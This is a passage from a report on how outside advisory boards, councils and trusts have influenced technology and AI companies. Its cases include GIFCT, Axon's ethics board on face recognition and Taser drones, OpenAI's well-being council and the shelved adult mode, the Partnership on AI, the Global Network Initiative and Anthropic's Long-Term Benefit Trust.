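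On a less favourable reading, the committee gave up some of its independence to get a hearing. Its goals for 2024 included more openness between itself, GIFCT and the board, and a stronger governance structure for the board. The 2025 plan addresses the board's governance mainly through support for the new bylaws. Much of the rest is services to member companies, such as quarterly threat briefings, on which the committee would seek feedback from GIFCT and the board. In its reply to the 2023 report, the board had encouraged the committee to concentrate on the threat landscape. The committee moved in that direction, and its request for assessments of members' moderation no longer appears in the plan.

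Both readings can be true. Calvert's work on biased advice suggests that the board will listen more to advisers who share its aims, so the committee may have gained influence over GIFCT's methods by giving up some of its chance to challenge GIFCT's goals. The committee still complained about subsidiaries in the same document, and it wrote that it would keep the independence it needed to give candid advice. But the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised advice on "strategy and priorities", which is more than help with a strategy that the companies have already adopted.

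A report on 2025 could show whether the narrower approach worked, but none is public. Under the current rules, one was due by the end of September 2025. In August 2026, GIFCT's governance page linked only to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 and the board's reply to the first. The committee may have written another report, and the board may have answered the 2024 report privately, since the rules do not require either to publish. GIFCT continued to publish its own annual report, in which it said it had strengthened a staff role to encourage regular exchanges with stakeholders.

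In 2025, Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network succeeded Ghayda Hassan as the committee's chair. In a letter thanking Hassan that June, GIFCT (2025) and its board described the committee's purpose as giving strategic and substantive advice in support of GIFCT's mission. They did not mention holding GIFCT to account, a task that is in the committee's rules and that the committee had described as its own in 2023.

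### Assessments by outsiders

BSR carried out the most thorough outside review of GIFCT between December 2020 and May 2021. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* explains that GIFCT paid for the review but BSR kept editorial control. The review criticised the founders' board, which suggests that BSR did have this control. BSR and GIFCT have since become partners in training member companies, so BSR would be a less independent judge of GIFCT today. The review also predates the committee's annual reports by more than two years, so it cannot show how the board handled them.

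Some civil society groups had objected to the committee before it had much chance to give advice. Human rights and civil liberties organisations answered the call for members with a letter to the founding companies setting out their concerns, which the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published. In a second letter, sent to GIFCT's executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, in July 2020, a coalition that included the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2020) warned that government seats on the committee created a risk of "extra-legal censorship". A government that cannot legally ban a post might use its access to the companies to have it removed. The coalition also criticised the growing scope of the hash database and GIFCT's lack of transparency.

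The present rules partly address this objection. Governments cannot hold a majority of the seats, and they must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support rights online. But some of the groups that objected may not have wanted any government on the committee. Adding another point of view can therefore make a board seem less legitimate to people whose trust it needs. An AI safety body that plans to seat security agencies beside civil liberties groups could face the same problem.

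Other critics thought GIFCT was doing too little. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, argued in *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* that the industry had failed to keep its promise of clear and effective standards for removing extremist content. A committee that satisfied this group by pressing for more removals would probably have alarmed the coalition that wrote to Rasmussen, and counting accepted recommendations could not show which of them was right.

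*The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, published in the newsletter newpublic, doubted whether an organisation that its members fund and govern has the power or incentive to demand changes from them. It added that companies could use their GIFCT membership as an excuse when asked what they are doing about safety, but gave no example of a company doing so. The board's later refusal to let the committee scrutinise members supports the doubt about GIFCT's power, because advisers who cannot examine a company's conduct are poorly placed to dispute a company's claim that its membership proves good behaviour.

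## Company advisory boards, case by case

Most public disputes between AI companies and their advisers have involved boards that advise a single company. Advisers at one firm resigned together and published the result of their vote. At another, someone told a newspaper what the advisers had said at a private briefing. There is less to examine at joint bodies, because the Frontier Model Forum never announced its board and GIFCT's committee put its complaints in annual reports.

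The company cases probably overstate how much influence an advisory board would have at an industry safety body, where the operating board must also approve its advice. However, a company that follows costly advice alone may lose customers to rivals, whereas an industry body could ask all its members to take the same precaution.

### Axon accepts advice on face recognition

Axon Enterprise makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that 94% of American police agencies use, and it is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it founded an AI Ethics Board to advise on civil rights and civil liberties. The Policing Project, a group at New York University School of Law, ran the board's meetings and research. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) lists the members' expertise as AI, computer science,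 privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy.

Axon's board included a computer engineer, several law professors, a policy researcher at OpenAI and the policy director of the Austin Justice Coalition, a Texas campaign group. A lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, brought a campaigner's knowledge but sat in a personal capacity. The board could only advise, but it published reports. Its members say Axon had promised to consult it before making major announcements about such products.

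The board's first report, in June 2019, covered face recognition. In response, Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products, including for body cameras, "given the current state of the technology", according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said at the time that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technological limitations.

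Axon adopted this advice, and the board probably influenced the decision. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft did not announce limits on selling face recognition to police until June 2020, so Axon was not copying them. But the technology matched faces less accurately in live video than in posed photographs, and a company loses little by giving up a product that doesn't yet work. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story, also credits a backlash from civil liberties advocates with pushing Axon and larger companies to hold back.

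A case that drew less attention may offer better evidence of influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members write that Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project says the board had objected to it. The tool already existed, so Axon had presumably meant to offer it, and the withdrawal is harder to explain without the objection. The members also credit themselves with Axon's support for laws on licence plate readers, and with a separate coalition through which community leaders comment on its products. Advisers have reason to overestimate their own effect, but these nine were leaving in protest and had little reason to flatter the company.

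### A vote against armed drones

Axon told its advisory board in 2021 that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, wrote the account with other members who had also resigned, so it gives mainly one side of the dispute.

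The board chose to examine only the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person from further away often use a gun. A drone could deliver the shock instead. The board designed a trial around that situation, with the best safeguards its members could think of:

- A human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first.
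- A legislature would have to authorise the local police to use it.
- The public would be able to see video of each incident.

The board also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce the use of force, and Axon agreed to pay a social scientist to review the research. Only three studies measured cause and effect. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often and did not use guns less. In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, although the researchers had not assigned the weapons at random. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in training exercises. These mixed results gave the board reason to doubt that Tasers would necessarily reduce violence.

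In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. Members on both sides agreed that the drone might save lives in a country where police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to try the drone in a few cities.

The majority doubted that police would keep to the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and the law often protects officers who break the rules from paying damages. Axon could vet an agency but not everyone the agency hired. In an average year, nearly 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a police agency. Drone engineers alone would have had little to say about these problems, which supports including members with different expertise. But the board's varied members still disagreed, and Axon could have cited four of its own advisers in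 favour of going ahead.

On 2 June 2022, before hearing the majority's reasons, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. This was less than three weeks after the vote and nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon told the board shortly before the announcement, and members pleaded with it to hold back. They had never evaluated the use of drones in schools, and the plan depended on live camera surveillance, which they had warned against for years. According to PBS, Smith said the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He had already proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book, according to Fortune (2022).

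Nine members resigned. They wrote that they had always known Axon could reject their advice and that it had done so before. They said that this time Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them.

Axon then paused the project. The vote alone can't have caused the pause, because Axon announced the drone after the vote. The resignations may have been enough, and Friedman and colleagues write that Axon paused in light of them. But *Taser-Drone Developer Axon Faces Newly Published Criticism* dates the pause to three days after the announcement, a day before the members published their statement, and says Axon cited public criticism. Axon may already have known that the members were leaving. EFF (2022) thanked both the board and the people who had complained on social media. Because all this happened within five days, the public record can't show whether the resignations or the public criticism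 would have been enough alone.

Axon also gave up little by pausing. Smith told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product", and a long way off. By January 2023, according to the former members, he was meeting teachers and policymakers to build acceptance for armed drones. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a rifle. The Markup (2023) concluded that Axon still appeared to be moving forward with its plan. The purchase alone doesn't prove this, since police use drones for many other purposes.

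### Face recognition returns

Axon held back on face recognition for about six and a half years. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force in the world to test Axon's body cameras with face recognition. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers took part. They received no alerts on duty, and trained colleagues checked possible matches later. The cameras compared faces with a list of 6,341 people police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants.

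Smith described the test as early-stage field research rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become "significantly more accurate". Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect accuracy, and that these effects can be worse for people with darker skin. Friedman said Axon should publish its own tests, and that he wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since the board judged it too unreliable to use ethically.

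Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the trial's facial matching for a week. Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need permission.

This doesn't mean Axon broke its word, since it had accepted the advice only for the technology as it was in 2019. But that condition left open how accurate face matching would have to become and who would decide when it was good enough. By 2025 the people who had given the advice had left, and Axon made the judgment itself. A count of adopted recommendations in 2020 would have included this one as a success without showing how temporary it was.

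### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI began consulting specialists on mental health and young people's development in 2025, after seeing people turn to ChatGPT in moments of severe distress. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) said the specialists would help the company "set priorities" and design safeguards, but that OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices. OpenAI formally introduced the group as the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025.

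OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) named six members in the version online in June 2026, though press reports put the council at eight. The six are researchers in psychology, computing and children's use of technology, and a former paediatrician who led a health foundation. Their expertise varies, but mostly within a few neighbouring fields, and OpenAI did not present any of them as representing parents, teenagers or other users. The council meets regularly with OpenAI's staff, but the company has not promised to publish the council's advice or reply to it in writing.

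OpenAI cites parental controls as an example of how it used such advice. It asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. The feedback may have had real influence, since a team can easily change a message it is still drafting. But the only account comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can compare the drafts.

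Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council had held its first formal session the week before. According to Fortune (2025), Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. He said OpenAI would still protect minors and respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

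A Wall Street Journal report made the council's reaction public in March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January, and that the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns.

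Calvert's argument about like-minded advisers suggests that OpenAI should have taken this objection especially seriously. The company had picked the members itself and had worked with many of them before, so they were unlikely to oppose it out of habit. But their unanimous warning did not change the company's plans at first.

### What delayed the launch

OpenAI has still not released adult mode. The order of events rules out some explanations for each delay.

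| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces erotica for adults, to start in December |
| December 2025 | Altman reportedly tells staff to focus on ChatGPT's core features until the first quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The council objects, and OpenAI continues |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch, citing higher priorities |
| Later in March 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the council's objection |
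| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the feature indefinitely |
| September 2026 | The feature still has no launch date |

The January objection cannot explain why OpenAI missed its December target. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* links that delay to a "code red" memo in which Altman told teams to focus on the main product.

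Press coverage of the council's objection can't explain the postponement in early March either, because the coverage came later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personalisation, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". The second reason could refer to the council's concerns, technical faults or both.

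Publicity about the objection could have contributed to the decision later that month. When the Journal's report appeared, OpenAI was hoping to launch in about a month, according to Futurism. OpenAI shelved the feature before the end of March without setting a new date. The timing is consistent with advice having more effect once outsiders hear about it, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop.

Some of those reasons were technical. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That reply suggests OpenAI did not consider the errors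 alone a reason to cancel.

Another fault may have been harder to fix, and OpenAI would have faced it with or without a council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which engineers struggled to filter out.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end adult mode. Some investors asked why it should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in the same week, and Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes both decisions as part of a move towards business software. The council is not reported to have warned about Sora, so the change of strategy might have ended adult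 mode even without the council.

The best sign of the council's influence is OpenAI's promise to carry out long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and "emotional attachments" before deciding on the product. Emotional dependence was one of the council's main objections. But OpenAI's own employees had warned of compulsive use and of chatbots displacing real relationships, so the company could have been responding to their warnings.

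Technical faults and a change of business priorities therefore explain the delay better than the council's advice does, although the advice may have contributed. Internal records could clarify the council's influence, for instance by showing whether OpenAI added a test for emotional dependence to its launch requirements soon after the January meeting.

In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had left adult mode without a launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content still applied. If OpenAI launches the feature after completing its research, outsiders can check whether it has dealt with the council's objections.

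### Boards that companies closed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, with eight members, mostly academics, and four meetings planned for that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her public statements on transgender people and immigrants. One academic resigned from the council, and Google closed it in early April, before it had met or given any advice.

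Both sides could appeal to diversity. A council advising on technology for a politically divided public has a reason to include conservatives, whose views were probably uncommon among Google's staff. People whom biased AI systems might harm also had a claim to be heard, and the employees thought James's presence showed that Google did not take that claim seriously. More expertise would not have settled the dispute, which was about whose interests the council should represent. Google had made the appointments itself, without a process that either side had agreed to.

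The council's closure shows that employees could change a Google decision within days. They knew about the decision early and could organise. Google also needed them, but could easily do without eight advisers who had not yet met. The closure is not evidence of whether Google would have followed the council's advice.

The Independent Reviewers of DeepMind Health had much better conditions. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, set up the panel in 2016 while it was developing an app to warn hospital staff about patients with kidney injury. Privacy campaigners had criticised DeepMind's access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. The reviewers were public figures, including a former member of parliament as chair and the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. They had a budget to commission their own investigations, access to staff and documents, and the right to publish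 what they found.

The panel published reports in 2017 and 2018. It paid outside specialists to examine the security of DeepMind's systems, and it pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Google. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel came to an end. The move made the reviewers' questions about Google more urgent, but they could no longer pursue them. Google may have closed the panel simply because it no longer fitted the new organisation, but the closure still ended the panel's scrutiny, and the panel had no say in the decision. Anthropic has given outsiders a more secure position through a trust that can choose company directors.

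Twitter's Trust and Safety Council lasted longer, from 2016 to 2022. By the end, about a hundred civil society groups and other outsiders advised the company on issues such as harassment, child safety and suicide prevention. In December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. The council's broad membership did not protect it from a new owner who did not want its advice.

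| Board | Formal powers | Contested matter | What the company did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, 2019 | Advice and published reports | Face matching on police cameras | Held back until a trial in 2025 | Poor accuracy, public opposition |
| Axon, 2022 | Advice, with a promise of consultation | Taser drones | Announced them after a vote against a trial, then paused | Public outcry, a product still years away |
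| OpenAI, 2026 | Advice at regular meetings | Erotic chats | Continued, then shelved the feature | Technical faults, investors, new priorities |
| Google, 2019 | Advice, but the council never met | One member's political views | Closed the council | None likely besides the protests |
| DeepMind Health, 2018 | Budget, access to staff and published reports | Ties to Google | Ended the panel when the team moved | Reorganisation |
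| Twitter, 2022 | Advice | The council's own future | Dissolved the council | New owner, cuts across the company |

### How company staff describe outside input

Interviews with staff can reveal routine uses of advice that never lead to a public dispute. *Going Public* (Groves et al., 2023) reports on interviews with practitioners at commercial AI labs and other experts about involving the public in AI development. Public involvement is a broader subject than advisory boards, but in both cases companies must decide when to ask outsiders and what to do with their answers.

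The interviewees generally thought that public participation could make AI more beneficial to society. They also described it as expensive and said that separate teams tended to organise it with little coordination across the company. Companies had little incentive to be open about it, and staff worried about exploiting participants. Groves and co-authors concluded that participants had no power over decisions and that their input had little lasting effect on the labs.

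This suggests that advice can fail without an executive rejecting it, because the team that asked for it has no authority over the product or has moved on to other work by the time the answer arrives. The study is now mainly useful as history, because AI companies have grown enormously since 2023 and some have set up formal councils. Staff who care about public participation are also probably more willing to talk about it, which would bias the interviews.

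### Why quiet influence rarely becomes public

Case reports are a poor basis for estimating how often advice works, because outsiders hear about some kinds of advice more than others. Suppose advisory boards give companies 200 pieces of advice, and 60 of them (30%) change what the companies do. If journalists learn of three of those 60 cases and 28 of the other 140, advice will seem to work only about 10% of the time (3 of 31 known cases).

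Companies can distort the record in the other direction. If they publicise 30 of the 60 cases in which they changed course, and outsiders learn of only seven of the other 140, advice will seem to work 81% of the time. OpenAI told the public about its council's feedback on parental controls, but the council's objection to adult mode came out through the Journal. Without that report, the delay in early March would have looked like an ordinary change of priorities.

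Confidentiality hides some of the clearest successes. Axon's board members signed agreements not to reveal unannounced products, and the former members' report on the drone includes only product details that Axon had already made public. If advisers persuade a company to drop an idea before it becomes public, they may never be allowed to say so. Failures are easier to discuss because the product becomes public when a company ignores the advice and launches it.

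Advisers are also unlikely to resign over the wording of a message to parents, so public conflicts mostly concern decisions that matter a great deal to the company, the advisers or both. The cases of Axon and OpenAI may therefore understate how much boards affect ordinary product design. But they may be more relevant to an AI safety body than an average across all advice, because such a body would most need its advisers when a precaution is expensive and a company wants to go ahead.

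## Bodies and trusts that give outsiders votes

Axon could announce its armed drones despite its advisers' vote because the vote was only advisory. The chair of GIFCT's advisory committee sits on its operating board but has no vote. Other organisations give outsiders binding votes. How much this achieves depends on what the organisation's board can decide, such as what an industry forum publishes or whether a company stops a product.

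### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, and over half were non-profits, civic groups or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The founders planned a board with equal numbers of company and non-company directors, so that neither side could win a vote without support from the other. Either the outsiders or the companies on such a board can block a joint position, but the Partnership's board cannot stop a member from selling a product.

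The members disagreed sharply about face recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported campaigns for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. The Partnership published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, which are a more likely cause than anything the Partnership had done.

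Steering committees of members and outside specialists guide some of the Partnership's projects, so its choice of committees affects its priorities. In 2020 its executive director, Terah Lyons, said it had not formed a committee or produced research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. But it had started an initiative on sharing AI's wealth and power more equally.

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019. It said in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, that it wanted to help create and enforce ways of holding AI developers accountable. It resigned on 13 October 2020, writing in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.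 It added that the Partnership's work could never match Access Now's positions, such as its call for a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance.

A body that includes sellers of face recognition was unlikely to support a ban, so Access Now's disappointment over this is weak evidence against giving outsiders votes. Access Now's complaint about the companies' conduct is more serious, although it comes from one member that stayed for about a year.

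Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement, including Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI). She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those issues, but she would not name the companies. Companies can enter a contest without changing their products, and outsiders cannot verify changes at companies she did not name.

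The Partnership produced better evidence in February 2023, when it published a framework of responsible practices for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to endorse it publicly, which made it possible to compare their products with a written standard. But lawmakers and journalists were also pressing companies to label such material, so a company that added labels may have been responding to them.

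Lyons left at the end of January 2021, as *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020) had announced. Her successor, Rebecca Finlay, wrote in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that the Partnership had worked from its founding to meet the AI field's need for community, a more modest aim than changing what members do. In 2025 the Partnership was still publishing voluntary guidance, such as guidance on detecting failures in AI agents. By then, two of its founders, Google and Microsoft, had also helped set up the Frontier Model Forum, where outsiders have no votes. Votes in one organisation give outsiders less influence if companies can take important work to another.

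### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives outsiders a say in judging individual companies. It began in 2008 as a response to growing government pressure on technology companies, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. Governments were demanding that companies censor material or hand over users' data. GNI's members are companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors. Companies hold half of its board seats, and the other three groups share the rest.

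Companies that join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promise to follow a set of principles on free expression and privacy. Outside assessors periodically examine each company's policies and a sample of the government demands it has received. GNI's board, which includes outsiders, then votes on whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles. Outsiders have no such vote at the Partnership on AI. But GNI's board cannot order a company to refuse a government's demand.

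EFF, a member from the start, resigned on 10 October 2013 after news reports that technology companies had taken part in secret surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Its letter listed Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Facebook among GNI's company members and praised the exchange of knowledge between them and outside groups (EFF, 2013). That exchange required honesty from both sides. In confidential meetings, human rights experts described the dangers facing vulnerable groups, and companies were supposed to be frank about how far they could protect users (Help Net Security, *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*).

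EFF said that the companies had been unable to share crucial information about government interference with their systems, and that it could not keep signing joint statements with them. It also doubted that even independent audits would find weaknesses that a government had secretly imposed. In January 2014 GNI's board found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were complying with its principles, although American secrecy law had kept the assessors from examining national security demands. The outsiders on the board therefore had a vote on the companies' conduct without being able to see how they handled these demands, which mattered most that year.

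The law forbade the companies to speak, so they were not simply being evasive. An AI safety body could face the same problem if a government classified the results of tests of, say, whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Outside members would then need security clearances, or their votes would rest on what the companies were free to tell them.

More outsiders left in 2016. The New York University centre behind *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) had joined GNI in 2013 and had spent the year before its departure urging GNI to become stronger. Seven telecommunications companies joined as observers in the week the centre announced it was leaving. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member that had once sat on the board, resigned that July. HRIC (2016) stressed the need for "meaningful compliance" with the principles and rigorous use of the system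 for enforcing them.

It is hard to show that GNI changed how companies behave. Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, two years after it joined, but Twitter began publishing similar figures in 2012 without being a member. GNI may have helped spread the practice, or companies may have wanted to show users that they were not handing over data freely.

### A review of forty initiatives

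The non-profit MSI Integrity spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives like GNI. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 of them. All had outsiders in their governance, set international standards that affected human rights, and had some way of checking that members complied. The reviewers looked at the scope of each body's standards, its monitoring, its procedures for complaints and compensation, and any evidence that it had improved people's lives.

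The reviewers concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*. The initiatives helped companies and their critics learn from each other and build trust, but they did not effectively hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or help victims obtain a remedy. The reviewers also found that the initiatives tended to entrench corporate power. The people whose rights were at stake, such as farm workers or villagers living near a mine, seldom had seats, and the campaign groups that did found it hard to push for major change from inside.

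An AI safety body's board can give half its votes to non-profits and still have no member who has lost a job to AI or lives near a data centre.

*Rethinking MSIs*, an essay from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic subtitled "Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast", disagrees with the verdict. It points out that the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed grave weaknesses in national and global governance. Government regulation, the usual alternative to voluntary bodies, may therefore fail too.

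The review also applied a demanding test, because an initiative could leave many people unprotected and still have made its members behave somewhat better than they otherwise would have. To measure that improvement, researchers would need to compare members with similar companies that never joined, but companies that volunteer for outside scrutiny may have been more careful from the start.

The results apply only partly to AI. A clothing company may have hundreds of distant suppliers to inspect, while an AI company trains and tests its most powerful models itself, so an assessor with full access could examine the most important decisions in one place. But AI companies have strong competitive and security reasons to refuse full access.

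### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, gives outsiders more direct power by letting them choose a majority of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the development of transformative AI. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers and had helped to design the trust. The trust has no authority over other AI companies or over industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

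Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds special Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors. In late 2023 it controlled one of five board seats, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. By 2026 it controlled four of seven.

Anthropic revised the structure in 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* set out the powers described in the company's filings:

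| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing a majority of the directors | The trust |
| Electing the other directors, and most other shareholder votes | The seven founders, who together hold 50.1% of the votes |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board (the trust has no direct power to do so) |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |

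The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains. Any four of them can therefore win an ordinary shareholder vote, whatever the other investors want. But they cannot use that vote to fill the trust's seats.

#### The trustees and their choices

The trust's membership changed several times in 2026. In January it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and two founding trustees left, CIOL reported. Ben Bernanke, an economist and former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* did not list Cuéllar among the trustees at that point. The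 others were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

These trustees have diverse expertise, but none of them represents a group that AI might harm. Bernanke is well qualified to judge a forecast of job losses, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workforces. But he has no mandate from the workers concerned. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, who was a trustee in 2023. The blogger thezvi called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

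So far the trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's choices a majority on the board. But R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that a majority of seven requires four directors, and Anthropic had not said who the fourth was. Kreps then left the board on 22 May. If the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, his departure left three of six, which is no longer a majority.

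Narasimhan now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust could most obviously affect safety priorities through this committee, although Anthropic has not published any decision that the committee changed. No public account describes the trust removing a director, or its directors outvoting management on safety.

The trust may still have had influence. If managers expect four of seven directors to reject a risky release, they may never propose it, and the board will not vote on it. But it is equally possible that the trust picked people whom the founders would have chosen anyway. Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan are all senior executives, and Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Narasimhan's appointment.

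The trustees also give advice. When Anthropic published its first policy on managing severe AI risks in 2023, it said that any change would need the board's approval after consultation with the trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees could not veto a change, but unlike ordinary advisers, they could later replace some of the directors who had ignored their advice.

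#### How others can overrule the trust

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, before Anthropic's filings became public, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Because the arrangement was experimental, Anthropic had allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch objected that the details were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

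The 2026 filings resolved part of this objection. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. It would then be hard for an investor such as Google or Amazon to remove the trust as an obstacle, and preventing that is one of the trust's purposes. But the trust is a weaker check on the founders, who run the company and may be as eager as an investor to release a product.

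The founders also gained a say over one of the trust's four seats. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, a board committee they control can help overrule that appointment. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said this had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. The change could matter in a close dispute, because the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors and would need a fourth vote from someone the founders had accepted.

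Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, The Standard reported. This allows an insider to help pick candidates for the board, although the trust was meant to limit insiders' power.

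### What a vote needs behind it

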